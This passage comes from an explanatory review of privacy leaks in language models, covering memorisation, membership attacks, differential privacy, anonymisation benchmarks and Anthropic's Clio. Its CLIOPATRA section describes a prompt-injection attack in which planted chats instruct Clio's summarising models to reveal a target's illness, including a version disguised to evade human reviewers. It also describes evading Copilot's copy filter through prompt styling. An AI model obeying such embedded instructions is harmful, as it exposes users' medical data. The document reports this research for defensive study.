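Developers often delete duplicate documents to reduce memorisation, but Hubble suggests this has limits. Wei and colleagues trained some models on reworded versions of each biography instead of exact copies. A search for identical passages would not have removed these versions, and an attacker could still recover the details from the models. When biographies were repeated many times, an attacker who knew only the name did better against the 8-billion-weight model trained on reworded biographies than against the one trained on exact copies.

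The results for chats were weaker. Given a username and ten possible descriptions of the person, such as one that mentions a hobby, the models did no better than chance at picking the right description. Given the description and ten usernames, they picked the right username at most 34% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing, and that was for chats inserted 64 times. So a model can link a username to a trait that the person's chats imply, although it took many copies here.

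Wei and colleagues also tried to remove memorised texts after training. They applied three unlearning methods, which adjust a finished model to erase particular data, to half of the texts they had inserted 256 times. Every method also damaged the model's recall of the other half, which the model was supposed to keep.

### Membership

A membership attack usually relies on the model's error, or loss, which tends to be lower on text from its training data. Researchers score these attacks by the chance that they rank a random training text above a random text from outside the training data. A score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For the biographies in the largest Hubble model, the best of four standard attacks scored as follows:

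| Copies in the training data | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At one copy, the attacker learns almost nothing. At 64 copies, the attacker can separate the two groups perfectly.

Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026) argue in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats* that membership attacks are generally a weak threat. They reviewed 13 influential attacks on classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories, so their evidence applies only indirectly to language models. None of the 61 pairings of an attack with a dataset that they examined met all four of their conditions: the target model performs about as well on new data as on its training data, it is accurate enough for real use, at least 95% of the records the attacker identifies as training data really are, and the attack is practical to run.

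Their requirement for correct positives depends on how many of the candidates were in the training data to begin with. One attack that they review correctly flags 7.3% of the training examples and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. Suppose an attacker tries it on 1,000 candidates:

| Candidates who were in the training data | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
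| 500 | 36.5 | 0.5 | 98.6% |
| 100 | 7.3 | 0.9 | 89% |
| 10 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 42% |

Many studies report only the first situation, which flatters the attack.

Jebreel and colleagues conclude that the loss of accuracy from DP is out of proportion to the threat, but their review doesn't fully support this. Of the 37 pairings with enough information to judge, 27 used models that did much better on their training data than on new data, and most of the models were well below the best available accuracy. Researchers therefore mostly tested the attacks on unrealistic models, which doesn't show that the attacks fail on realistic ones. The 95% threshold is also strict, since an insurer might act on a suspicion that is 89% likely to be right. Finally, DP limits attacks that nobody has invented yet, which a review of existing attacks can't assess.

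Membership in a training set is most revealing when the dataset is sensitive. If a clinic trains a model only on messages from its epilepsy patients, confirming that someone's message was in the data reveals that the person has epilepsy. Jebreel and colleagues accept that cases like this can breach privacy.

### Models trained with differential privacy

Google trained VaultGemma with ε ≤ 2 and tested it by giving it the first 50 tokens of about a million samples of its training text. According to *VaultGemma*, the testers counted exact matches with the next 50 tokens and near matches, which could differ by up to 10%. In this test, every Gemma model trained without DP reproduced some of its training text, but VaultGemma reproduced none, even though it used the older training recipe of Gemma 2. A million samples is a small part of the training data, so the result doesn't conflict with the passages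 that Diwan and colleagues extracted.

The loss of quality goes beyond general knowledge. VaultGemma answered 52% of a set of easy science questions correctly, against 71% for Gemma 3. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible ending to a short description, VaultGemma scored 39%, compared with 61% for Gemma 3 and 48% for GPT-2, a model from 2019.

DP also affects whether a model's statements are true. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, studied fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model further on a smaller dataset. They fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles and asked it to write articles on given titles. A program split each article into single claims and checked them against Wikipedia. For AI products that were newer than GPT-J's original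 training data, the average shares of correct claims were:

| Model | Correct claims |
|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 32.9% |
| Fine-tuned without DP | 37.7% |
| Fine-tuned with DP, ε = 16 | 33.8% |
| Fine-tuned with DP, ε = 8 | 31.6% |

These differences are small, and the one between no DP and ε = 16 was not statistically significant for this group of articles. But human checkers found the same pattern. In the better articles, the source supported 54% of the claims from the model without DP and 32% of those from the model with ε = 16. Ramesh and colleagues had expected the DP models to leave out rare facts, but the models often wrote false claims instead, apparently because the noise in training spreads probability over more possible next words, including wrong ones. DP limits what a model learns from any single record, whether the record contains a fact about a medicine or someone's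 home address.

In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) tested whether DP fine-tuning prevents extraction. They planted 800 email addresses and phone numbers in the fine-tuning data of four small models, each between 1 and 50 times. Their attacker knew the text that came just before each address or number. With ordinary fine-tuning, the attacker recovered none of 50 values tracked in Gemma 2 after one copy, 36% after five, 90% after ten and 98% after fifty.

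With DP at ε = 5, the attacker recovered nothing in 9,600 attempts across the four models. Ten random tries for each value also failed. Used without the added noise, clipping (the step that limits each example's influence) delayed extraction in two of the models but didn't prevent it. In Gemma 3, it raised the extraction rate at fifty copies from 62% to 83%.

The guarantee doesn't explain all of this success. An ε of 5 covers one copy, and for a phone number that appears fifty times the bound rises to 250, which excludes nothing. The noise protected the repeated values much better than the mathematics promises, at least against these attacks. It also made the models much worse at other tasks. The table gives their accuracy at sorting news stories into four topics and at judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither:

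| Model | Copies at which the attacker recovered half, without DP | News topics, without DP → with DP | Sentence pairs, without DP → with DP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion weights) | 10 | 90% → 78% | 79% → 47% |
| Gemma 2 (2 billion) | 10 | 90% → 83% | 87% → 74% |
| Gemma 3 (1 billion) | 50 | 90% → 75% | 75% → 58% |
| VaultGemma (1 billion) | More than 50 | 89% → 48% | 54% → 32% |

Guessing would score about 33% on the sentence pairs, so VaultGemma learned nothing useful about that task with DP. Better methods may reduce this loss of accuracy. In a June 2026 talk, *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, Sinha (2026) presented the software behind VaultGemma as a tool for companies that want to fine-tune models on their own data.

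VaultGemma's row also shows that DP protects only the data of the training run that uses it. When Noor and colleagues fine-tuned VaultGemma without DP, the attacker recovered 46% of the values planted fifty times. Likewise, if a developer applies DP only to the fine-tuning, a model pretrained without DP keeps whatever it memorised earlier.

### Why blocking exact copies protects less

A defence that takes less computation leaves the model unchanged and blocks any output that matches the training data. GitHub's Copilot, which writes computer code, has offered a filter that rejects suggestions with a match of roughly 150 characters. Ippolito and colleagues found that they could get round it by changing the style of the prompt. Copilot did not complete a famous function from the video game *Quake* when prompted normally, but it wrote out the whole function when the researchers put a comment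 mark at the start of each line or gave the variables French names.

Ippolito and colleagues built a filter that blocks all exact copies. Each time the model picks a token, the filter checks whether that token would complete a sequence from the training data, and if so the model has to pick another. The models still produced near copies, with a changed spelling or "&" in place of "and". When the researchers counted these as well as exact copies, they found up to twice as much memorised text, although they caution that their measure of a near copy is imprecise.

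A trivial change in wording can be enough to get personal data past a filter. If a filter blocks the sentence "Anna lives at 12 Mill Road", the model can still answer "Number 12, Mill Road" when someone asks where Anna lives. The filter checks only the wording, and the information remains in the weights. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the filter. A filter can also help with a membership attack, because a refusal suggests that the blocked text was in the training data.

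The limit set by differential privacy (DP) applies to everything the model's weights produce, including paraphrases and translations. DP also has greater drawbacks, as the results above show. Ippolito and colleagues wrote in 2022 that these drawbacks were why no leading large language model used it.

### How serious is this leak?

Mireshghallah and Li call word-for-word leakage of pre-training data "overrated". Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from web-scale text. They argue that these datasets are so large and varied, and developers go over them so few times, that text appearing fewer than four times poses no significant risk. They consider fine-tuning the real danger because it uses less data, goes over it more often and comes last. Fine-tuning data also commonly includes what users have typed. They rely mainly on a study by Borkar and colleagues for this part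 of the argument.

Hubble supports them on rare text. A standard membership attack could detect almost no trace of a biography that appeared once in the training data, and the model forgot texts that appeared only early in training. It memorised late texts more, which also fits their explanation of fine-tuning, since fine-tuning always comes after pre-training.

The weak point is the assumption that personal data is rare. Mireshghallah and Li themselves report that a web archive from December 2024, of a kind that many developers train on, contained about 12,000 working passwords and access keys, and that 63% of these appeared on more than one page. Someone's phone number may likewise be on an employer's site, a club's site and several directories that copy from each other. Hubble's 8-billion-weight model memorised biographies during pre-training after 16 copies, even when the copies were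 reworded. It's hard to say how many copies a current commercial model would need, because such models train on far more text, which dilutes each copy, but are also larger, which makes memorisation easier.

The experiment by Noor and colleagues partly supports the claim about fine-tuning. Ten copies were enough to expose most of the planted values in two of the four models. But one copy led to almost no extraction there either, and the setup favoured the attacker because the models were being trained to pick out personal details from text. In both stages, the number of copies seems to determine most of the risk. The danger can fairly be called "overrated" for someone whose details appear on a single web page, but not for someone whose details appear on dozens.

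Mireshghallah and Li also counted papers to show where researchers' effort had gone. They used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, to find 1,322 papers on AI privacy in the proceedings of eight leading conferences from 2016 to 2025 and sort them by the kind of leak they address. The sorting was 96% accurate on a sample of 50. The largest group, 48.4%, or about 640 papers, dealt with leaks of training data. It includes work on extraction, membership attacks, DP training and unlearning.

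Another 43.6% of the papers, or about 576, fell under direct exposure of chats, so researchers have studied the problem of who receives a prompt. This group covers models that run on the user's own device, audits of how companies collect prompts, confidential computing, and homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on data that stays encrypted. But the figure overstates the attention to prompts, because the group also includes federated learning, a training method. The count also begins years before ChatGPT and was not limited to papers about language models. Mireshghallah and Li don't give a separate figure for prompts sent to chatbots.

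They object that most methods in this group assume the company never collects the data, although the popular services do. Better encryption would not help someone who agreed to data collection without noticing, or whose chats a court has ordered a company to keep. The other 8% of papers cover inferring personal traits (5.8%), leaks through AI agents and retrieved documents (2.0%), and using AI to gather scattered facts about a person from the web (0.2%, about three papers).

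### When a prompt becomes training data

Both risks arise when a provider fine-tunes a model on its users' conversations, as some providers' terms allow. The developer can train the model to predict only the response in each conversation, or the whole text, including the user's prompt. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* (2026) uses the whole text in one experimental setup to test whether someone who knows a response can recover the private prompt behind it. Training on responses alone would not necessarily keep personal details out, because chatbots often repeat them. An answer to the message from Leeds might begin "Since you're 34 and newly diagnosed with epilepsy".

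Judging by the experiments with single copies, one message like this is probably at low risk. But someone with epilepsy may mention it in fifty conversations over a year, and Hubble's reworded biographies suggest that using different words each time wouldn't prevent memorisation. If the service also saves personal details and adds them to every new prompt, it repeats them automatically. All of this is used in fine-tuning, the last stage of training, and a model is least likely to forget what it learns then.

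Differential privacy applied to each conversation separately would give this user a weak guarantee. User-level privacy would work better, and the provider knows which account sent each conversation. But the provider would need to keep some link between a user's conversations until training ended, which conflicts with the practice of detaching chats from accounts to protect privacy.

DP with a small ε for each account would protect the conversations from strangers who queried the new model, but not from the provider, which had already received them in readable form.

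## Experiments on removing identity from stored conversations

A provider that holds readable conversations can remove identifying details before sharing them with researchers, contractors or the public. It can also keep the conversations to itself and publish only statistics about them. Neither method hides the text from the provider, so the experiments measure how much other people can learn from what it releases.

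### Working out traits from cleaned text

A program that blanks out names, places, dates and numbers can miss traits that a text reveals without stating them. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) was the first thorough study of how well language models infer such traits, a task called attribute inference. In one example, a forum commenter described getting stuck at a junction on the way to work while "waiting for a hook turn". GPT-4 placed the commenter in Melbourne, where drivers make this unusual manoeuvre.

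The researchers collected 520 public Reddit profiles with 5,814 comments. They spent about 112 hours reading them and recording what they could infer about eight traits, including location, age, income and relationship status. GPT-4's first guess matched their answer 85.5% of the time, and one of its first three guesses matched 95.2% of the time. It did best on sex (98%) and worst on income (63%). The answers came from the researchers, not the Reddit users, so these figures measure how closely GPT-4 matched careful human readers. GPT-4 made its guesses at about a hundredth of the cost of human readers.

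They then cleaned the comments with a commercial tool from Microsoft's Azure service, set to remove places, people, organisations, dates, ages, numbers and sums of money. GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from 86% to 55%. The tool helped most with traits that the writers had stated outright. The table covers the five traits that the tool is meant to handle, sorted by how hard the researchers had found each one to work out:

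| Difficulty | Accuracy on the original text | Accuracy on the cleaned text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (stated directly) | 85% | 44% |
| 2 | 78% | 59% |
| 3 | 78% | 64% |
| 4 (often needs a web search) | 84% | 53% |
| 5 (hardest) | 69% | 62% |

People may write differently to a chatbot than on a forum. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) uses real chatbot conversations. Zaman and Garimella paid 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan for their complete ChatGPT histories and asked them their age, gender and country. An open model, Llama 3.3, removed every message in which it found users describing themselves by age, gender, family role, religion or ethnic background. The same model then guessed each user's traits from the remaining messages.

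The scores below are weighted F1 scores, which combine how often the model's answers are right with how many members of each group it finds. The best possible score is 1.

| Trait | Always guessing the commonest group | Conventional classifier | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Age (four brackets) | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

When the model settled on the right country or gender, it had typically done so after the first 5% of the history.

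The country score probably overstates how much identifying information would remain after careful cleaning. The paper's introduction also describes removing names of people and places, but its methods section describes using the name-finding program only for a separate count of what users disclose. The filter's instructions don't mention where someone lives either, so a question about bus times in Lagos could have stayed in the conversations. But some clues would survive any cleaning. The Brazilian users were identifiable mostly because they wrote in Portuguese.

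Gender and age are a better test, since the filter did target them. The model hardly beat the conventional classifier on age, and it identified none of the 59 users aged 45 or over. It did clearly better on gender, but its explanations relied heavily on stereotypes. It classified 165 of the 360 women as men, often because they had asked technical questions. Cleaned histories therefore expose people who fit the stereotypes, while others get a wrong label that an advertiser might still act on.

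### From traits to a name

A guessed age and country narrow the search for a person, as William Weld's birth date and postcode did, but don't identify anyone on their own. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model could go on to identify the person. They found 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, whose profiles linked to their pages on LinkedIn, where people post their careers under their own names. They removed names, links and usernames, then gave an AI agent with web search a description of each person based on the remaining text of their posts. The agent named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no answer for the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

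Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that the 67% success rate is too high for the average user, because people who link their accounts are less guarded than most. A second test used data closer to stored chatbot conversations. Anthropic had published transcripts of its AI interviewing 125 scientists about their work, with some identifying details removed. Lermen and colleagues tested the agent on 33 of the scientists. It named 11, and the researchers judged 9 of these names correct, though they had no certain way to check. Scientists are easy to identify because they publish papers about the same projects they describe in interviews, while the person in Leeds with epilepsy may have no public page that mentions the condition.

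Longer histories make a match more likely. In another experiment, Lermen and colleagues split the comments of 9,781 Reddit users into two sets, one from a general film forum and one from specialist film forums. They then tried to match each user's comments across the sets using only the films mentioned and the opinions about them. When the method was set so that 90% of its matches were correct, it matched 3% of users who had mentioned one film in both sets and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

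### How well cleaning tools work

*RAT-Bench* (Krčo, Yao and colleagues, 2026) measures how many people a reader can still identify after a tool has cleaned a text, whereas most tests count the names and numbers removed. The researchers took the traits of 100 people from United States census data, invented matching names, phone numbers and addresses, and had GPT-4.1 write medical consultations, chatbot conversations and meeting transcripts around them. After each tool had cleaned the texts, GPT-4.1 acted as an attacker and guessed the traits. A person counted as re-identified if the attacker recovered a direct identifier, such as a phone number, or enough other traits to have more than a one-in-five chance of picking the right person out of the whole population. This threshold comes from guidance that recommends k-anonymity with k = 5 for released data.

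| Tool | Details stated plainly | Details in unusual forms | Details only implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 98% | 32% |
| Azure | 22% | 33% | 21% |
| Presidio (free Microsoft software) | 41% | 77% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 with Anthropic's redaction prompt | 26% | 58% | 19% |
| Average of all tools tested | 44% | 69% | 28% |

Krčo and colleagues made the benchmark hard by choosing people whose traits made them easy to single out, so a tool would probably do better on a random group of users. Azure did best on the texts with explicit details, partly because it also deleted many harmless words, which makes the cleaned text less useful. A tool that replaces words at random under a form of differential privacy, with ε = 11, did worst on explicit details, leaving 88% of people identifiable on average. That fits the earlier calculation that many words stay unchanged at such a large ε.

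Krčo and colleagues also tested a method in which one model repeatedly rewrites the text while another tries to guess the person's traits. When they gave the rewriting model the exact list of traits to hide, 2% of people with plainly stated details remained identifiable. With a general list like those commercial tools use, 56% did. A provider cleaning millions of conversations can't draw up the exact list in advance.

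Newer tools have improved on this, but unevenly. *Localizing Text Anonymization for Trustworthy AI* (Chew, Yao and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt the benchmark with Malaysian names, identity numbers and census data. In Malaysian English, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, left 21% of people identifiable when the texts stated details plainly and 24% when they stated them in unusual forms. OpenAI's Privacy Filter left 18% and 59% identifiable in Malaysian English, and 42% and 83% in Malay. Claude cut the rate for implied details from 35% to 7%, a much bigger drop than any tool in the original benchmark managed. However, the researchers had reworked 61 of the 100 texts with implied details by hand to make the clues strong enough to test, so that result needs repeating on ordinary conversations.

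Huang, Haffari and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Privacy Auditing*, propose a way to measure how exposed a particular document is before an organisation releases it. They simulate an attacker and calculate a shortlist of people that contains the document's true subject with, for example, 90% probability. A hospital could then hold back any document with a shortlist of only three people. The guarantee covers only the simulated attacker, so a new model, or even a new prompt, requires a new calculation.

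### Clio: publishing descriptions of groups

A provider can avoid releasing conversations at all and describe only what large groups of users do. Anthropic built a system for this, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe. It works in five steps:

1. Extract. A model reads each conversation and answers a set question, such as what the user wants, with instructions to leave out personal details.
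2. Cluster. A program turns the answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and groups the similar ones.
3. Drop small clusters. The program discards any cluster with fewer than a minimum number of conversations or accounts.
4. Summarise. A model reads a sample of the answers in each remaining cluster and writes a title and a short description, again with instructions to omit personal details.
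5. Audit. Another model rates each description for privacy, and the program deletes those that fail.

The Leeds message might become "asks for advice after an epilepsy diagnosis" in the first step and end up in a cluster about living with neurological conditions. Analysts see only the cluster. In a test on 5,000 real conversations, Tamkin and colleagues found no private information in the final descriptions.

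Like k-anonymity, the third step sets a minimum group size. But members of a k-anonymous group share the same quasi-identifiers, while members of a Clio cluster are only similar, and the model that writes the cluster's description may include a detail from just one of them. Tamkin and colleagues explain that such rich descriptions make it difficult to apply k-anonymity or differential privacy formally, so they rely on several imperfect layers of protection.

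A minimum cluster size also protects someone only if the reader doesn't control the rest of the cluster. If a cluster needs 50 conversations and one person wrote 49 of them, that person can attribute anything in the description that didn't come from their own conversations to the remaining one.

### CLIOPATRA: filling a cluster with planted chats

*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) describes an attack that exploits this weakness. The attacker knows a target's age, gender and at least one symptom, and wants to learn their illness. The attacker sends the chatbot 49 chats that mention those facts, so that Clio will group them with the target's conversation. The chats also contain hidden instructions for Clio's models to copy the text unchanged and name the illness in the cluster's description. If the target's conversation joins the planted ones, the cluster reaches 50 and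 Clio describes it. Otherwise, Clio discards the cluster and the attacker learns nothing.

The researchers ran a local copy of Clio on real chats from a public collection, adding invented medical conversations as targets. They tried several families of models in Clio's steps. In the version of the attack below, the attacker answers only when a description names an illness:

| Models running Clio | Chats analysed | Symptoms known | Targets for whom the attacker gave an answer | Answers that were right |
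|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 1,000 | 1 | 65% | 98% |
| Claude | 1,000 | 1 | 17% | 100% |
| Claude | 1,000 | 5 | 26% | 100% |
| Claude | 100,000 | 5 | 2% | 100% |

The widely quoted 65% figure comes from the Qwen models, and Anthropic did not write Clio's instructions for those models. The attack succeeded less often against Claude and as the number of chats grew, because in a larger set the target's conversation was less likely to be grouped with the planted ones. But at 100,000 chats, the attacker could still confidently identify 2% of the targets' illnesses. Guessing from the known symptoms alone would have been right about half the time for those targets.

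The audit step did not help. Across the model families, the auditing model flagged none of the 163 descriptions from which the attacker extracted the illness. It gave more than half of them the highest privacy rating, on the grounds that they contained no names or places and that age and gender are common information. That reasoning holds for a general reader, but not for someone who already suspects that a particular 47-year-old man with chest pain is in the data.

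Annamalai and colleagues told Anthropic about the attack before publishing. They report that the company questioned how feasible it was, accepted that this class of attack poses a risk, and said it was looking at better filters and tighter access to the system. The issue became more pressing in August 2026, when Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) announced that three outside research groups had each used Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, to study about 250,000 conversations. Anthropic also published the resulting clusters.

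Before publication, Anthropic commissioned a privacy audit from a laboratory at Imperial College London. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), the auditors had two weeks and $1,000 of Claude credits to examine the clusters, and could not re-identify any user. They did link one cluster to a popular open-source project. Anthropic does not count this as a privacy violation because the link does not identify a person or small group, but it still plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users per cluster.

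The appendix also considers planted chats, an attack it calls possible but "far out of proportion to the reward". Anthropic reveals the dates of a study only afterwards, draws conversations at random from a very large number, and has staff check every cluster. Random sampling makes the attack considerably harder. If a study samples one conversation in a hundred, an attacker has to plant about 4,900 chats to get 49 into the sample, and any particular conversation by the target still has only a 1 in 100 chance of being included.

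Annamalai and colleagues reply that giving outside researchers access creates attackers the audit left out, since a researcher or a researcher's friend could know a study's questions and dates in advance. They also designed a version of the attack to get past human reviewers, in which the cluster's description reads like a harmless request to write a paper about covid-19 and a certain disease. With Claude running Clio, this version worked about as often as the undisguised one.

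The audit and the attack are compatible. The auditors worked from finished clusters, so they could not test what happens when someone plants chats beforehand. Annamalai and colleagues tested this, but on a small copy of the system in which the target's conversation was always present. Nobody has shown that the attack works on Anthropic's live system. The present risk to an ordinary user is probably low, but that depends on attackers finding the attack too much effort, and a higher minimum cluster size would only increase that effort.

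OpenAI instead sorts conversations into fixed categories and publishes only totals that cover at least 100 users, so there is no free text where a model could reveal a user's illness. Annamalai and colleagues argue that planted chats could still push a small group over the threshold, though they have not tested this.

### Urania: a guarantee for the summary's readers

Differential privacy protects against planted chats because its guarantee holds even if an attacker wrote all but one of the conversations. In *Urania*, Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025) at Google built a version of Clio on this principle.

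*SHIP* (2026) describes a newer system of the same kind. A model extracts a short description and some keywords from each conversation, and a clustering method with added noise groups the conversations. For each cluster, the program counts how many conversations contain each keyword, adds noise to the counts and releases the keywords with the highest results. A model then writes the cluster's description from those keywords alone. Because the noise is added before this step, the privacy guarantee covers the description whatever the model does. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026), in which Google researchers applied Urania to users' prompts about images, likewise notes that the method does not need a model to redact personal details perfectly.

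Suppose an attacker plants 49 chats in the same cluster as the Leeds message, and none of those 49 mentions an illness. The count for "epilepsy" is 1 with the Leeds message and 0 without it. If the noise typically shifts a count by 1 or more, the attacker can't tell these cases apart, and the released keyword may be an illness that nobody in the cluster has.

Annamalai and colleagues ran their attack on a worst-case version of Urania in which the keywords were the possible illnesses. The table gives the share of the attacker's answers that were right:

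| Models | Clio | Urania, ε = 50 | Urania, ε = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 100% | 100% | 51% |
| Llama | 100% | 58% | 35% |
| Claude | 100% | 65% | 48% |
| Gemma | 100% | 71% | 15% |

The noise clearly helped, but the formal guarantee does not explain why. At ε = 25, it allows one person's conversation to make a result about 72 billion times as likely. The researchers chose such weak settings to compare Urania with Clio's auditor, and they warn that these settings would not give adequate protection in the worst case. Kairouz also co-wrote the Urania paper, so the comparison is not entirely independent.

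It is less clear how much the guarantee reduces quality. Annamalai and colleagues report, citing Liu and colleagues, that even weak privacy settings make Urania noticeably worse on several measures, including how many of the users' topics it covers. In Google's image study, however, evaluators preferred Urania's descriptions to those written without differential privacy. These findings can both be true, because a description made from common keywords may read well even if the noise hides topics that only a few people raised. Losing those topics is hard to avoid, because a topic that three people mention looks much like one that a single person mentions.

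The guarantee also covers one conversation at a time, so it is weaker for someone who discusses the same subject in many conversations, just as a training-time guarantee is weaker for someone whose data appears in many records.

Even a small ε for each user would limit only what readers can learn from the published descriptions. In both Clio and Urania, a model first reads every selected conversation in full on the provider's machines. Anthropic's threat model for shared data leaves out the company's own handling of user data, its internal use of the tool and the security of its servers. Tamkin and colleagues describe using Clio to uncover a network of accounts generating spam, which Anthropic then banned. That was a reasonable use, but it required the company to trace a cluster back to the accounts behind it. For Urania's guarantee to hold against someone who later broke into the provider's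 files, the provider would have to delete the original conversations and the extracted keywords and keep only the noisy results.

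## Measurements of what people tell chatbots, and what they think happens to it

How much a provider can learn from stored conversations depends on what people write in them. Providers don't release most of these conversations, so researchers have had to collect chats from users, and each collection method introduces some bias.

### What people write

WildChat is a public collection of a million conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, from people who got free access without an account in exchange for letting their chats be published. *Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024), the early benchmark for what people tell chatbots, sampled 5,000 of its English conversations, with only one per hashed IP address (an internet address scrambled in a way that still distinguishes users) so that a few heavy users would not dominate. Without that filter, story writing was the most common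 task.

They ran the conversations through Microsoft's Azure service, the kind of tool that Staab and colleagues used to clean Reddit comments. It flagged identifying details in over 70% of the queries, although WildChat's creators had already removed such details once with another tool. It also flagged them in 48% of translation requests and 16% of code-editing requests. Someone who pastes in a letter to translate also pastes in the names it contains, though few people would think of this as disclosure. Code can contain secrets too. Azure labelled some strings as international bank account numbers, but none of them were. Most were access tokens, which work like passwords for online services.

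The researchers then had GPT-4 look for sensitive topics, checked 20 conversations per topic by hand, and dropped a topic that GPT-4 identified poorly. Almost 15% of the queries mentioned something sensitive that a detector of names and numbers isn't built to find, such as drug use or sexual preferences. One user asked how much cannabis to put in a glass of milk, and Azure flagged nothing in the query.

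The 70% figure overstates how often people revealed something about themselves. Organisation names were among the most common details, so a question about a well-known company could count. Azure also mislabelled fragments of code as web addresses. In many conversations, people asked for stories full of names, and the researchers often couldn't tell whether a character was a real person.

WildChat's users were also unusual. They knew that strangers would read their chats, which may have made some of them more careful. Mireshghallah and colleagues suggest that others may have chosen the service because it hid them from OpenAI, which would help explain the many erotic stories and attempts to get around the model's rules.

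Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Bowling with ChatGPT*, avoided much of this problem by paying 300 people to request their ChatGPT histories and donate them. The participants could do this because European data protection law gives people the right to a copy of their own data. The histories contain about 138,000 conversations from December 2022 to January 2026. Participants presumably wrote most of them without expecting researchers to read them.

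GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, checked each user message against the law's definition of personal data and found personal data in 35% of conversations and 22% of turns (a turn is one message and its reply). The most common kinds were locations, details of family and friends, health, business information, and personal views and feelings. About half of the conversations on health contained personal data, as did more than half of those on mental health, job searches and drafting emails. People disclosed personal data in over 35% of turns when they treated ChatGPT as a companion, compared with 18% to 20% when they used it as an adviser or assistant.

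The share of participants who disclosed personal data rose from between 60% and 70% early on to over 90% after GPT-4o's release in May 2024. Karnam and colleagues suggest that participants may have come to trust the system more. Part of the rise may also come from people chatting more, which gives them more chances to disclose something. The participants were heavy users, with at least 100 conversations each, and people with very private histories may have declined to take part. GPT-4o's labels for personal data were right 79% of the time in a check of 262 turns.

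The rate was higher in the ChatGPT histories that Zaman and Garimella collected in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. Before they removed anything for their inference test, their model flagged personal information in 34.5% of 1.24 million messages. Of the flagged messages, 25% were about job and education, 19% about lifestyle and habits, 12% about mood and personality, and 11% about location. Just 1.5% were mainly about the user's age and 0.3% about gender. There is little sign that people became more guarded with experience, since disclosures were spread fairly evenly over time, with 52% in the first half of the average history.

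This rate is less certain than the size of the sample suggests. The instructions for flagging a message mention age, gender, family role, religion and background. The same model later sorted the flagged messages by subject, and only about 11% fell into those categories. Either the model flagged messages much more freely than its instructions allowed, or it sorted many of them wrongly.

The two sets of donated histories suggest that between a fifth and a third of messages contain something personal. The range is rough because the histories came from different countries and the studies defined "personal" differently.

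### A measurement of mental-health conversations

Counting disclosures doesn't show how complete a picture a reader could build from one conversation. Measuring that requires knowing the truth about the person, and collecting real therapy-like chats along with medical facts would itself put people's privacy at risk. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (Wang, Keedy and colleagues, 2026) therefore used simulated users based on 240 profiles from a national US health survey, 80 each from people with low, moderate and serious distress. Claude Sonnet 4.6 played each person, with instructions to write casually and keep personal information private by default. GPT-5.4 played the chatbot without seeing the profile.

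GPT-5.4 then read each finished conversation and tried to infer 21 facts from the profile, offering up to three guesses for each. On average it found evidence for nine. Its first guess was right 76.5% of the time, and one of its guesses was right 94.3% of the time. A single conversation therefore exposed, on average, 33% of a profile if only first guesses count and 41% if all guesses do. In the worst case, the model recovered 15 of the 21 facts about a 43-year-old woman who worked in medicine, including her diagnoses of anxiety and depression.

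To check whether the simulated users were realistic, the researchers ran the same analysis on transcripts of real counselling sessions. The real sessions also contained evidence for about nine facts each, but often not the same ones:

| Fact | Evidence in simulated chats | Evidence in real counselling | First guess right in simulated chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental-health conditions | 98% | 58% | 95% |
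| Whether the person is in counselling | 94% | 88% | 89% |
| Severity of depression | 86% | 27% | 73% |
| Age | 47% | 88% | 87% |
| Occupation | 45% | 26% | 65% |
| Education | 28% | 60% | 58% |
| Sex | 25% | 86% | 100% |

The rates differed significantly for 17 of the 21 facts. The simulated users mentioned symptoms much more often than real clients did, and revealed their age or sex much less often. So the results probably overstate how often people reveal a diagnosis and understate how often they reveal the ordinary traits that help a reader identify them. The real clients were also talking to human counsellors, who may draw out different things than a chatbot does.

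Of the 240 conversations, 239 exposed at least one of six sensitive mental-health facts, and 45% exposed all six. These rates are less surprising given that the researchers had told each simulated user to seek support for a difficult period. Some facts were also easy to guess. Distress had only three possible levels, so three guesses were bound to include the right one.

Exposure hardly depended on how distressed the person was and depended only weakly on how long the conversation was. If that holds for real users, keeping a conversation short would not protect them much.

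### Which uses of their chats people object to

*Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025) asked users directly what they consider acceptable. The survey uses contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory that privacy depends on whether information moves in a way that fits the setting where someone shared it. The theory describes each movement by the kind of information, the person it concerns, the sender, the recipient, and the rule that governs the transfer.

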